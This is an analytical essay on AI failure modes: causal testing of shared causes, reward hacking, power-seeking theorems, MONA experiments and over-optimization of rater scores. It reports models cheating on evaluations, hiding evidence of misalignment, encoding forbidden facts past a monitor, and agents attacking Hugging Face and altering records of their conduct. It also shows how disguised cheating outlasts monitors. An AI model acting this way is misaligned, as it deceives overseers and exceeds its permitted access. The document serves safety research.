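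Collier is therefore right that continuous progress gives people more chances to learn, but it does not give them a second chance after a takeover. How useful those chances are depends on how similar systems Before are to systems After. The analogies with space probes and Bob show that a change of conditions can be a serious obstacle. It is not always one, since, as a participant in the same discussion noted, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. None of these analogies provides a probability, which the book's case for near-certain catastrophe needs. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this objection in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will stay insufficient even with extra time and help from advanced AI.

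### Counting deception once

Deception is the hardest entry to sort because it can be a failure and can also hide one. Suppose a coding assistant says it ran tests when it did not. The false report is the failure, so it belongs in the first factor. Now suppose an AI has a harmful goal and behaves well in tests so that its developers will release it. The harmful goal is the failure, and the deception raises the probability that the developers miss it.

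To see how double counting happens, take the earlier values and suppose that 60 percent of systems with a harmful goal hide it. Developers miss 80 percent of the hidden goals and 5 percent of the others. The overall probability of missing a harmful goal is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

which is the value used before, so the probability of catastrophe is still 3 percent. Someone who then listed "deceptive AI" as a further danger might calculate 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 2.88 percent, and add it to the total. But the 3 percent already includes those cases, so the new total of 5.88 percent would be almost twice what it should be.

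Deception still deserves a lot of attention. If none of these systems hid their goals, developers would miss only 5 percent of them and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 0.3 percent, even though harmful goals would be as common as before. In this example, deception accounts for most of the danger but doesn't cause the failures it hides.

Christiano doubts that AIs will hide how capable they are while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because developers constantly train them to do impressive work, and that training will select against systems that hold back. This is a good reason to expect warning of dangerous abilities. It is less reassuring about goals, because an AI could do excellent work and still hide what it would do with more power.

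The same distinction limits Christiano's reply to point 13, that once researchers solve deceptive good behaviour, they can study the problems it masked. This works for problems that already exist in the systems they are studying, but if a problem first arises in a more capable system, researchers can't find it in earlier ones, even if those are honest.

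## Stating a shared cause so that it can be tested

The failures on a list may still look alike after we remove repeats and conditions that produce no failure themselves. Wang and colleagues, for example, trace padded answers, sycophancy, made-up reasoning and tampering with the evaluator to Goodhart's law. These four behaviours may have a common cause, or Goodhart's law may only be a description that fits them all.

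### Causes and descriptions

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to put people to sleep. Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, calls the phrase a byword for explanatory failure, but notes that some recent philosophy seems to permit explanations with much the same structure. The doctor's answer has some content, since it places the cause in the opium rather than in, say, the wine that the patient drank with it. But it doesn't help us predict or prevent opium's other effects.

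"All of these are Goodhart's law" has a similar weakness. Every case of reward hacking involves a gap between reward and intention by definition, so no experiment could find a case without one. The law also covers more than one mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe four, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

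- In the regressional form, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
- In the extremal form, the proxy and the goal go together in ordinary cases but come apart at the extremes. Longer answers might be better up to a page and worse after that.
- In the causal form, the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Accurate answers may tend to contain more references, but adding references to a wrong answer does not make it right.
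- In the adversarial form, an opponent games the proxy, as an AI would if it rewrote the tests that score its code.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the regressional form of Goodhart's law looks like the easiest to beat, because a statistical correction can allow for the imperfect match between the proxy and the goal. A statistical correction would not stop an AI from rewriting its tests. Showing that two failures both fall under Goodhart's law therefore doesn't show whether one remedy would work on both.

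Wang and colleagues sort remedies by which of the three forces in their hypothesis they act on, so researchers could weaken a single force, such as the strength of optimization, and see which failures decline. If weakening any one of the forces reduced all four behaviours, that would be good evidence of a common mechanism. If each remedy helped with a different behaviour, the hypothesis would only be a shared name for several causes.

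### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea of a common cause a precise form in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He started from two events, A and B, that occur together more often than chance would predict:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Reichenbach held that there are three possible explanations. A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the third case, C makes each event more likely, and A and B become independent once C is held fixed:

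P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

Reichenbach called this C "screening off" A from B. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through with numbers, is a travelling theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady are seldom ill, but they tend to be ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is bad on 10 percent of nights, and each actor falls ill with a probability of 80 percent after bad food and 10 percent otherwise, both will be ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with 2.9 percent if their illnesses were independent. But once you know that the food was bad, the probability that she is ill is 80 percent whether or not he is ill.

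The example also shows that a real shared cause can explain why failures tend to occur together without explaining every joint failure. On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88 percent, so roughly one double illness in eight is a coincidence.

In data about AI, two failures can occur together without sharing a cause. Their definitions may overlap, as in a study that counts flattery as both sycophancy and deception. One failure may also lead to another, as when an AI cheats on a task and then lies to cover it up. Psychiatrists face the same problem because, as *The P-factor and its genomic and neural equivalents* notes, one disorder may develop into another.

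Two things can also be correlated just because both rise over time. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread, but nobody thinks they share a cause. Two AI failures that both became more common with each year's models would be correlated too, even if they had no common cause.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lack of correlation that there is no shared cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* includes the condition that the probability of the common cause must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If every model in a study had the same kind of training, that training cannot explain why some fail more than others, so comparing the models would not reveal it as a cause, even if it produces every failure.

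### A model with ten failures

A small invented model shows what a shared cause does to a list. Suppose there are ten possible failures and one root cause, which is present with a probability of 20 percent. Each failure occurs with a probability of 80 percent if the root is present and 5 percent if it is absent. Once we know whether the root is present, the failures are independent of one another. The probability of any particular failure is

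0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

and the probability that any particular pair both occur is

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

If the failures were independent and each had the same 20 percent probability, any given two would occur together only 4 percent of the time. If they share a root, finding one failure makes it 80 percent likely that the root is present, which raises the probability of any other failure from 20 to 65 percent. Sharing a root also lowers the probability of at least one failure on the list from about 89 percent to 52 percent.

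The model is simpler than any real case. All ten failures depend on the root to the same degree, none of them causes another, and there is no second root. If there were a second root, the failures would still be correlated after the first was held fixed.

### What correlations between models show

Two studies have looked for this kind of pattern in real language models, with different results. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used 904 test scenarios to score 24 models on 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, strategic deception and acceptance of correction. The behaviours were positively correlated in 95.3 percent of pairs, and a single underlying score for each model accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation. Self-preservation was the one behaviour that did not fit this pattern.

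In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found less unity in the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77 percent. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to its truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one benchmark often came with a lower score on another. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found that safety weaknesses were "not monolithic" and tended to cluster in particular areas of risk, although a few were nearly universal.

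The two factor studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested mainly refusal and truthfulness, which leaves out many of the failures that are usually listed. Petrova and Burden covered more of those failures, but they tested fewer models than behaviours, and the same AI model scored every behaviour, which may have made the scores more alike.

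Even a strong general factor would not identify a cause. Petrova and Burden's factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of the models' general capability, and they acknowledge that it might simply reflect developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once. Psychiatry has had the same difficulty for years. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) describes five competing theories of what the general factor of mental disorder represents, including neuroticism, impulsivity and low cognitive functioning.

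### Four tests

To find a cause, researchers have to change something. In medicine, according to Hill (1965) in *The environment and disease*, the decisive question is whether changing a feature of the environment changes how often a disease occurs. For a proposed shared cause of AI failures, that question leads to four tests.

The first is removal. If researchers remove the cause and change nothing else, all the failures it is supposed to produce should become rarer. In the ten-failure model, the probability of each failure would fall from 80 to 5 percent in systems that had the cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) treats experimental evidence of this kind as the strongest available. But removing a cause is different from adding a treatment. Aspirin relieves both headaches and fevers, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause either. Similarly,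 if a round of safety training reduced both sycophancy and deception, that would not show that they had a common cause.

The second test is whether a larger dose of the cause brings more of each failure. Hill gave weight to the finding that deaths from lung cancer rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Shimonovich and colleagues are more cautious, because a third factor can easily produce the same pattern. For example, models that have had more reinforcement learning may also be more capable, and so better at deceiving people. A better-controlled experiment would give every model the same amount of training and vary only the share of tasks on which cheating earns a higher reward.

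Third, the failures should be rare where the cause is absent. This test is stricter than the removal test. Nobody develops tuberculosis without the bacterium, whereas heavy drinking is thought only to make the disease more likely by weakening the immune system. If removing a proposed cause cut the rate of a failure from 80 to 40 percent, the cause would be real, but something else would also produce the failure. This test works best on systems that never had the cause, since a behavior may persist after the training that produced it has stopped.

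The last test is whether the proposed cause predicts something that isn't already on the list, such as a new failure or a setting in which the old ones will not occur. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis seems to imply that if developers close one loophole and keep training just as hard, the model will move to another that the evaluator also misses. Goodhart's law, used only as a label, doesn't let us predict when that will happen. Shimonovich and colleagues also recommend checking an outcome that the proposed cause could not plausibly affect. If removing a cause of sycophancy also made a model worse at arithmetic, the experiment probably changed something besides that cause.

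### Reading a mixed result

Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on the same tasks. They reward the first copy for the final result alone, and the second only if its steps are sound as well. In this invented experiment, reward hacking occurs in 40 percent of the first copy's test cases and 8 percent of the second's, and deception occurs in 30 percent and 6 percent. Sycophancy occurs in 50 percent for both.

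The simplest reading is that rewarding only results is a shared cause of reward hacking and deception but not of sycophancy. Someone who had claimed that it caused all three should drop sycophancy from the claim. Calling sycophancy a form of reward hacking would not justify keeping it, because the two responded differently to the same change in the experiment.

Sycophancy might have a second cause strong enough to sustain it alone, such as raters who enjoy flattery. In that case, rewarding results could still contribute to sycophancy in other circumstances, even though removing those rewards made no difference here. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the raters' bias toward flattery as well and compare the copies again.

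The other complication is that the model may have lied only to hide its cheating, in which case the reward caused the cheating and the cheating caused the lies. The researchers cannot use the removal test alone to distinguish this from the reward causing each failure separately, since both failures decline in either case. They could check by keeping the original reward but choosing tasks on which cheating is impossible. If the lies disappeared, deception would be a consequence of reward hacking rather than a separate effect of the reward.

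### Causes at different levels

Hill also observed that the cause of an illness may be immediate and direct, or remote and indirect. The candidates for a shared cause of AI failures differ in the same way, and a market, a training method and a learned goal could all belong to one chain. For example, competition could lead a company to use a cruder reward, training on that reward could make the model seek approval, and the model could then flatter and deceive to get it.

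In a chain like this, holding a nearer cause fixed makes the remoter ones irrelevant. If the company's reward is crude, it no longer matters whether haste or ignorance made it so. This does not make competition any less of a cause, but it does make its effect smaller. Take the crude reward as the root in the ten-failure model, and suppose that a company uses one with a probability of 50 percent under heavy competition and 20 percent otherwise. Each failure then has a probability of

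0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

under heavy competition. Easing the competition would reduce this to 20 percent, while fixing the reward would reduce it to 5 percent. On the other hand, competition could also cause harm by another route, for example by shortening the tests before release, and fixing the reward would do nothing about that.

A government might reasonably call competition the cause because it can regulate a market, while an engineer might call the reward the cause because she can rewrite it. They would disagree only if one of them claimed that the other's cause made no difference. An experiment could settle part of that dispute by having companies under different degrees of competitive pressure train their models with the same reward. If the models still failed at different rates, some of the harm from competition would be occurring through something other than the reward.

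## Testing outcome-based training as the shared cause

Outcome-based training is the easiest of the five candidate causes for engineers to change, because they decide what to reward. The argument that it is the shared cause starts with how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before its program is run against tests. If the program passes, the simplest algorithms make every step in the attempt more likely, including those that did nothing useful or cheated. An agent that looked up the expected answers, copied them into its program and reported that it had fixed the bug would become more likely to do all three.

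### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a model can attempt a task in two ways. Honest work earns the reward 30 percent of the time, and an exploit earns it 90 percent of the time. At first the model tries the exploit in only 1 percent of its attempts. It is convenient to track the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the exploit's share of attempts divided by the share of honest work. They start at

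ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.6

and reach zero when the two are equally common. Let each update raise the log-odds by a learning rate of 0.1 times the difference in success:

0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The exploit accounts for half of all attempts after 4.6 / 0.06, or about 77 updates, and for 99 percent after another 77. By then the share of attempts that end in an honest solution has fallen from 30 percent to 0.3 percent. The average score has risen from 31 to 89 percent over the same period, which makes the model look almost three times as capable.

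Real algorithms usually start more slowly, because they learn only from the attempts they sample, which seldom include a rare exploit. The exploit can spread even if the model doesn't want the reward or know that there is one.

By the same arithmetic, a monitor can remove visible cheating and leave disguised cheating in place. Suppose the developers add a monitor and give no reward for any cheating it catches. If it catches the exploit 80 percent of the time, the exploit succeeds in 18 percent of attempts (0.9 × 0.2). Honest work is rewarded more often, so the exploit dies out. A disguised version that the monitor catches only 10 percent of the time still succeeds in 81 percent of attempts. Even if the model first tries it once in a thousand attempts, the disguised version becomes as common as honest work after about 135 updates.

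Flattery fits the pattern too, wherever a rater's approval is the result that counts. Power-seeking takes a longer argument.

### From earning rewards to seeking power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical reason why many rewards might favour collecting passwords or avoiding shutdown, even though a reward for passing tests does not obviously do so. Its lead author, Alex Turner, also objected to dividing alignment into outer and inner parts.

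The paper models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

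Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect, and E is the average. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

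For example, let the reward of each state be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end has to take the reward there, so the power of that state is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the average of the better of two random numbers is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average would be 9/10.

The central proof works by swapping rewards. In a simple example, the left path at a fork leads to one resting place and the right path leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the left-hand place's reward with that of one of the right-hand places makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap.

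Shutdown usually corresponds to a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent could end up in any of ten states, each equally likely to carry the highest reward, shutdown is the best one for only one reward function in ten. The theorem for this case assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, such an agent would tend to avoid dying immediately, even under rewards unrelated to the game's usual score.

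The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite problems, and trained networks are rarely optimal. They also weight every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to choose good ones.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to bring the argument closer to real training by considering all the goals that would have earned an agent the same rewards in training. These goals can disagree about a choice that never came up, such as whether to accept shutdown, and the paper argues that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. But this assumes that training gives the agent a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) remarks that such results replace one idealization with another, and it leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

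*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, in particular that it maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. Its author expects results of this kind to predict behaviour better if future agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

The theorems start from a goal and an environment, regardless of how the agent was trained, so an agent that learned its goal by imitating people would have the same reasons to keep its options open. Outcome-based training may contribute foresight, though. In Turner and colleagues' example, if the agent counts only the next reward (γ = 0) and the states' rewards are drawn from the same distribution, both paths are equally likely to be best, so keeping options open gives no advantage. When the only reward comes at the end of a long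 task, early steps are valuable only for what they make possible later.

Punishing power-seeking wherever it appears might not help, for the same reason the monitor failed in the worked example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that because power is often useful for earning reward, negative feedback could reward a system for seeking power discreetly.

### Taking later results out of training

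The previous section imagined training two copies of a model, one on results alone and one on its steps as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran a real experiment that comes close to this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

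where r₁ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are the rewards for later ones. MONA adjusts the step to maximise

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. An early step that sets up a later exploit therefore gains nothing when the exploit succeeds, unless the overseer already approved of the step.

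The researchers compared the two methods in three artificial settings. They gave both methods the same rewards, so only the reach of the optimization differed.

In the coding setting, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that all had the same right answer, which made the program trivial to write. Models trained this way scored well on their own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA models earned less reward during training but did better on the thorough tests. Both methods sampled the trick, but MONA did not reinforce it. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start because it was already too good at such problems to leave room for improvement.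 They think this instruction affected what it learned.

The second setting involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it in the rewritten text. The models had encoded it in the tone. One model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but described identical finances more doubtfully when the teacher was English. When the researchers switched only the nationality, these models' performance fell sharply. The MONA models did about as well as possible without nationality,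 and the switch did not affect them.

Pressure for results only partly explains this apparent deception. The reward for good loan decisions explains why the model used nationality, but the monitor does not explain why it did so covertly. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality openly, but the model still hid its use of nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began, and that this habit shaped which strategies it found during training.

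In the third setting, a simple grid of squares, the researchers varied the training horizon, which is how far ahead the agent was trained to maximize reward. The agent had to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. By first pushing a block in front of the camera, the agent could collect the reward twice. It did not learn this trick with a short horizon, but became more likely to learn it as the horizon grew. Outcome-based training therefore passes the dose test here, though only in a small environment with two blocks.

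The best evidence comes from an experiment that reintroduced the suspected cause. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but approval now depended on the outcome, and the models went back to encoding nationality in their summaries.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding setting, a model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win a high rating immediately. MONA limits how far ahead training optimises, which doesn't help if the evaluator misjudges the current step. The experiments therefore separate rewarding later results from rewarding something the evaluator has misjudged,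 two causes that are often grouped together as "outcome-based training".

Removing later results can also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have found it. The researchers present MONA as preparation for far more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

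### What a model learns from hacking

Outcome-based training would be a much more powerful shared cause if learning to cheat on some tasks changed a model's behaviour on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) that models that learned to hack their rewards in training became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers changed how the training framed hacking, the broader misalignment decreased, although the models continued to hack their rewards.

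Wang and colleagues suggest how the spread might happen. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for exploiting flaws in a score may come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then direct its efforts at any evaluator it encounters. This would explain concealment and strategic behaviour under testing, but not why framing should matter. If reward alone determined what a model learned, two models that hacked equally often for equal reward should behave alike elsewhere, regardless of framing.

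The same behaviour may teach a model different things depending on whether the model was asked for it. Developers can try to use this difference through inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", found that only instructions whose meaning fitted the trait worked. The proposed explanation is that an instruction to misbehave makes bad behaviour less surprising, so the algorithm has less to change in the model as a whole. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instructions to misbehave that drew out the most bad behaviour before training tended to leave the least afterwards.

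There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on inoculation. The work on eliciting traits used only fine-tuning on examples, so it did not show that the technique works in reinforcement learning. Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions. Suppressing one trait could also affect another, as when inoculating models against writing in Spanish changed how much they learned to write in capitals, for reasons the researchers could not identify. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Most worryingly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that common remedies can hide broad misalignment, so that a model could behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when something in the conversation resembled its training.

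Even so, the framing result is hard to explain by reward alone, and it fits Turner's view of training well. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, a caution that applies to his own theorems about power. In the worked example, 77 updates made an exploit as common as honest work, but they did not determine what the model would do in a new situation. It might have acquired a habit of editing tests or a general tendency to do whatever raises a score, and both would earn the same reward in training. Only the general tendency would give an agent much reason to tamper with its logs or keep a password.

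Even if Turner is right, outcome-based training can still cause reward hacking, because an exploit can become more common in a model that does not seek reward. But Turner's argument does weaken the claim that a model that hacks will go on to plan for reward and seek power to secure it. Longer and more varied tasks may favour that kind of planning, as the hard-core post argued against Turner, but this is a prediction about training that the theorems do not establish.

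If the framing result holds up in other models, outcome-based training is an indirect cause of wider misalignment. Rewarding results leads to hacking, which leads to wider misalignment only under some conditions. Developers could then reduce the wider failures without removing the incentive to hack, but their models would still cheat.

### Cheating by recent models

There is plenty of evidence that recent models still cheat outside purpose-built experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR tries to measure how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures,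 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if such open misconduct came to light, more serious tendencies such as systematic power-seeking probably would too. It would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The monitor in the worked example produced this pattern.

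The problem extends beyond one company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and reported that all five had tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

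The evidence is less clear on whether this amounts to concealment. AISI found that the models often wrote no reasoning about cheating. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Models that did this were misbehaving, but they concealed little because they gave their bad justifications openly.

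In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents could already produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

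This resembles what we would expect from Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. When an apparent obstacle blocked one exploit, the agents put their effort into finding another. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own conduct. The attack shows how a system can seek unauthorized access because it helps with a score, without any general tendency to seek power.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. This fits the explanation less well, because training that rewards each agent for its own result would not obviously produce it. Training may have rewarded shared success, or the agents may have learned something broader than how to raise their own scores, and the incident is compatible with either.

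The incident has no comparison group, because nobody ran the same agents after training that rewarded sound steps. It is therefore unknown whether they would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's five models also lack a comparison group, since developers use reinforcement learning on all their leading models. Nor does the incident show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because its tasks were impossible to complete honestly. In the worked example, such tasks would reduce the 30 percent to zero.

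METR's investigation also left out the earlier incidents in training, which might have been more informative about causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants independent researchers to answer in future cases, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to the training runs that reinforced it. An answer would move the evidence from merely suggestive to something closer to a removal test, especially if a developer then repeated the training without those runs.

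### Failures that do not need a reward for results

Another of the four tests is whether the failures are rare where the proposed cause is absent. Deception probably isn't rare without outcome-based training. *AI Deception* lists imitation of training data as a source of deceptive tendencies, alongside flawed rewards and goals that generalize badly. People bluff and lie in the text from which language models learn, and a model can reproduce this before anyone rewards it for a result. The loan experiment suggests something similar on a small scale, since the habit of leaving nationality unmentioned seems to have preceded the outcome-based training. Broad misalignment can also follow from fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning.

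Sycophancy depends on errors by human raters, because flattery doesn't improve ratings from people who aren't swayed by it. Power-seeking has the weakest experimental support of the four failures. The theorems show why a far-sighted agent with almost any goal might keep its options open, and in the Hugging Face attack, agents took access they should not have had. But neither provides a comparison of power-seeking in systems with and without outcome-based training.

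The experiments support merging some entries on a list of failures, even if they look like different dangers and might otherwise get separate probabilities. In MONA's settings, writing tests that are too easy, blocking a camera and encoding a forbidden fact all became rare or disappeared when later results stopped affecting the reward for earlier steps. Sycophancy, power-seeking and deception learned by imitation should remain separate entries for now.

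Outcome-based training also cannot reinforce an exploit that a model never tries, so the first 1 percent in the worked example must come from imitation, chance or earlier training. If developers made the exploit a hundred times rarer before reinforcement learning began, so that it started in 0.01 percent of attempts, it would still become as common as honest work after about 154 updates instead of 77. The exploit would never take over if it succeeded no more often than honest work.

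## Testing the limits of human evaluation as the shared cause

An exploit can score higher than honest work only if the evaluator gets something wrong. The argument for a shared cause is that human raters reward what looks good to them. They like to hear that they are right, they can't check every step of a long answer, and they don't see everything a system did. Training on their ratings would therefore favour flattery, polished errors and concealment, since all three raise the rating without improving the work. If that is correct, better evaluation should make all three rarer.

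### Choosing the best-rated answer

A short calculation shows how rating errors accumulate. Suppose that

rating = quality + rater error

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone collects 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. Ratings vary more than quality does, because they also contain the error. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the top rating is about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a rating is real. With averages of 0, it is

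expected quality = rating × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. Here the fraction is one half, so the winning answer has a quality of only about 1.8. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 instead, the top rating falls to about 2.8 but the quality rises to 2.2.

| Answers to choose from | Top rating (error 1) | Its quality | Top rating (error 0.5) | Its quality |
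|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Error makes up the same fraction of the winning rating however many answers there are. But choosing from more answers raises the winning rating, so the gap between rating and quality widens from 1.1 with ten answers to 2.7 with ten thousand.

Averaging the ratings of four people whose errors are independent would halve the typical error, but it would not reduce errors that all four share, such as a liking for praise. Shared errors are also the ones a model can learn, because they favour the same kind of answer every time, while errors caused by one rater's bad mood do not.

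### Over-optimization without human error

In the calculation, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, only more slowly than the rating. In real optimization, quality can eventually fall. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this but found human labels too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would prefer. When they optimized a language model against the smaller models, the large model's score for the answers rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

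For selection among n answers, they found that the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized outputs have moved from the original model's. The α term describes the early gain and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

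Gao and colleagues point out that random error of the kind in the calculation can't produce the later fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values.

Gao and colleagues' experiment contains no human error, because the large model's judgments are correct by definition. Over-optimization can therefore occur even with a perfect evaluator, as long as training uses an imperfect copy of its judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by real labellers, which their set-up leaves out, would cause further problems.

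Later work has extended the result without adding human evaluators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula from the same study also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Over that 500-fold increase in feedback, √(log M) rises by only about 40 percent, so more ratings allow harder optimization, but the benefit grows slowly.

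### Flattery in the ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, directly examined whether human judgments contribute to sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also increased it.

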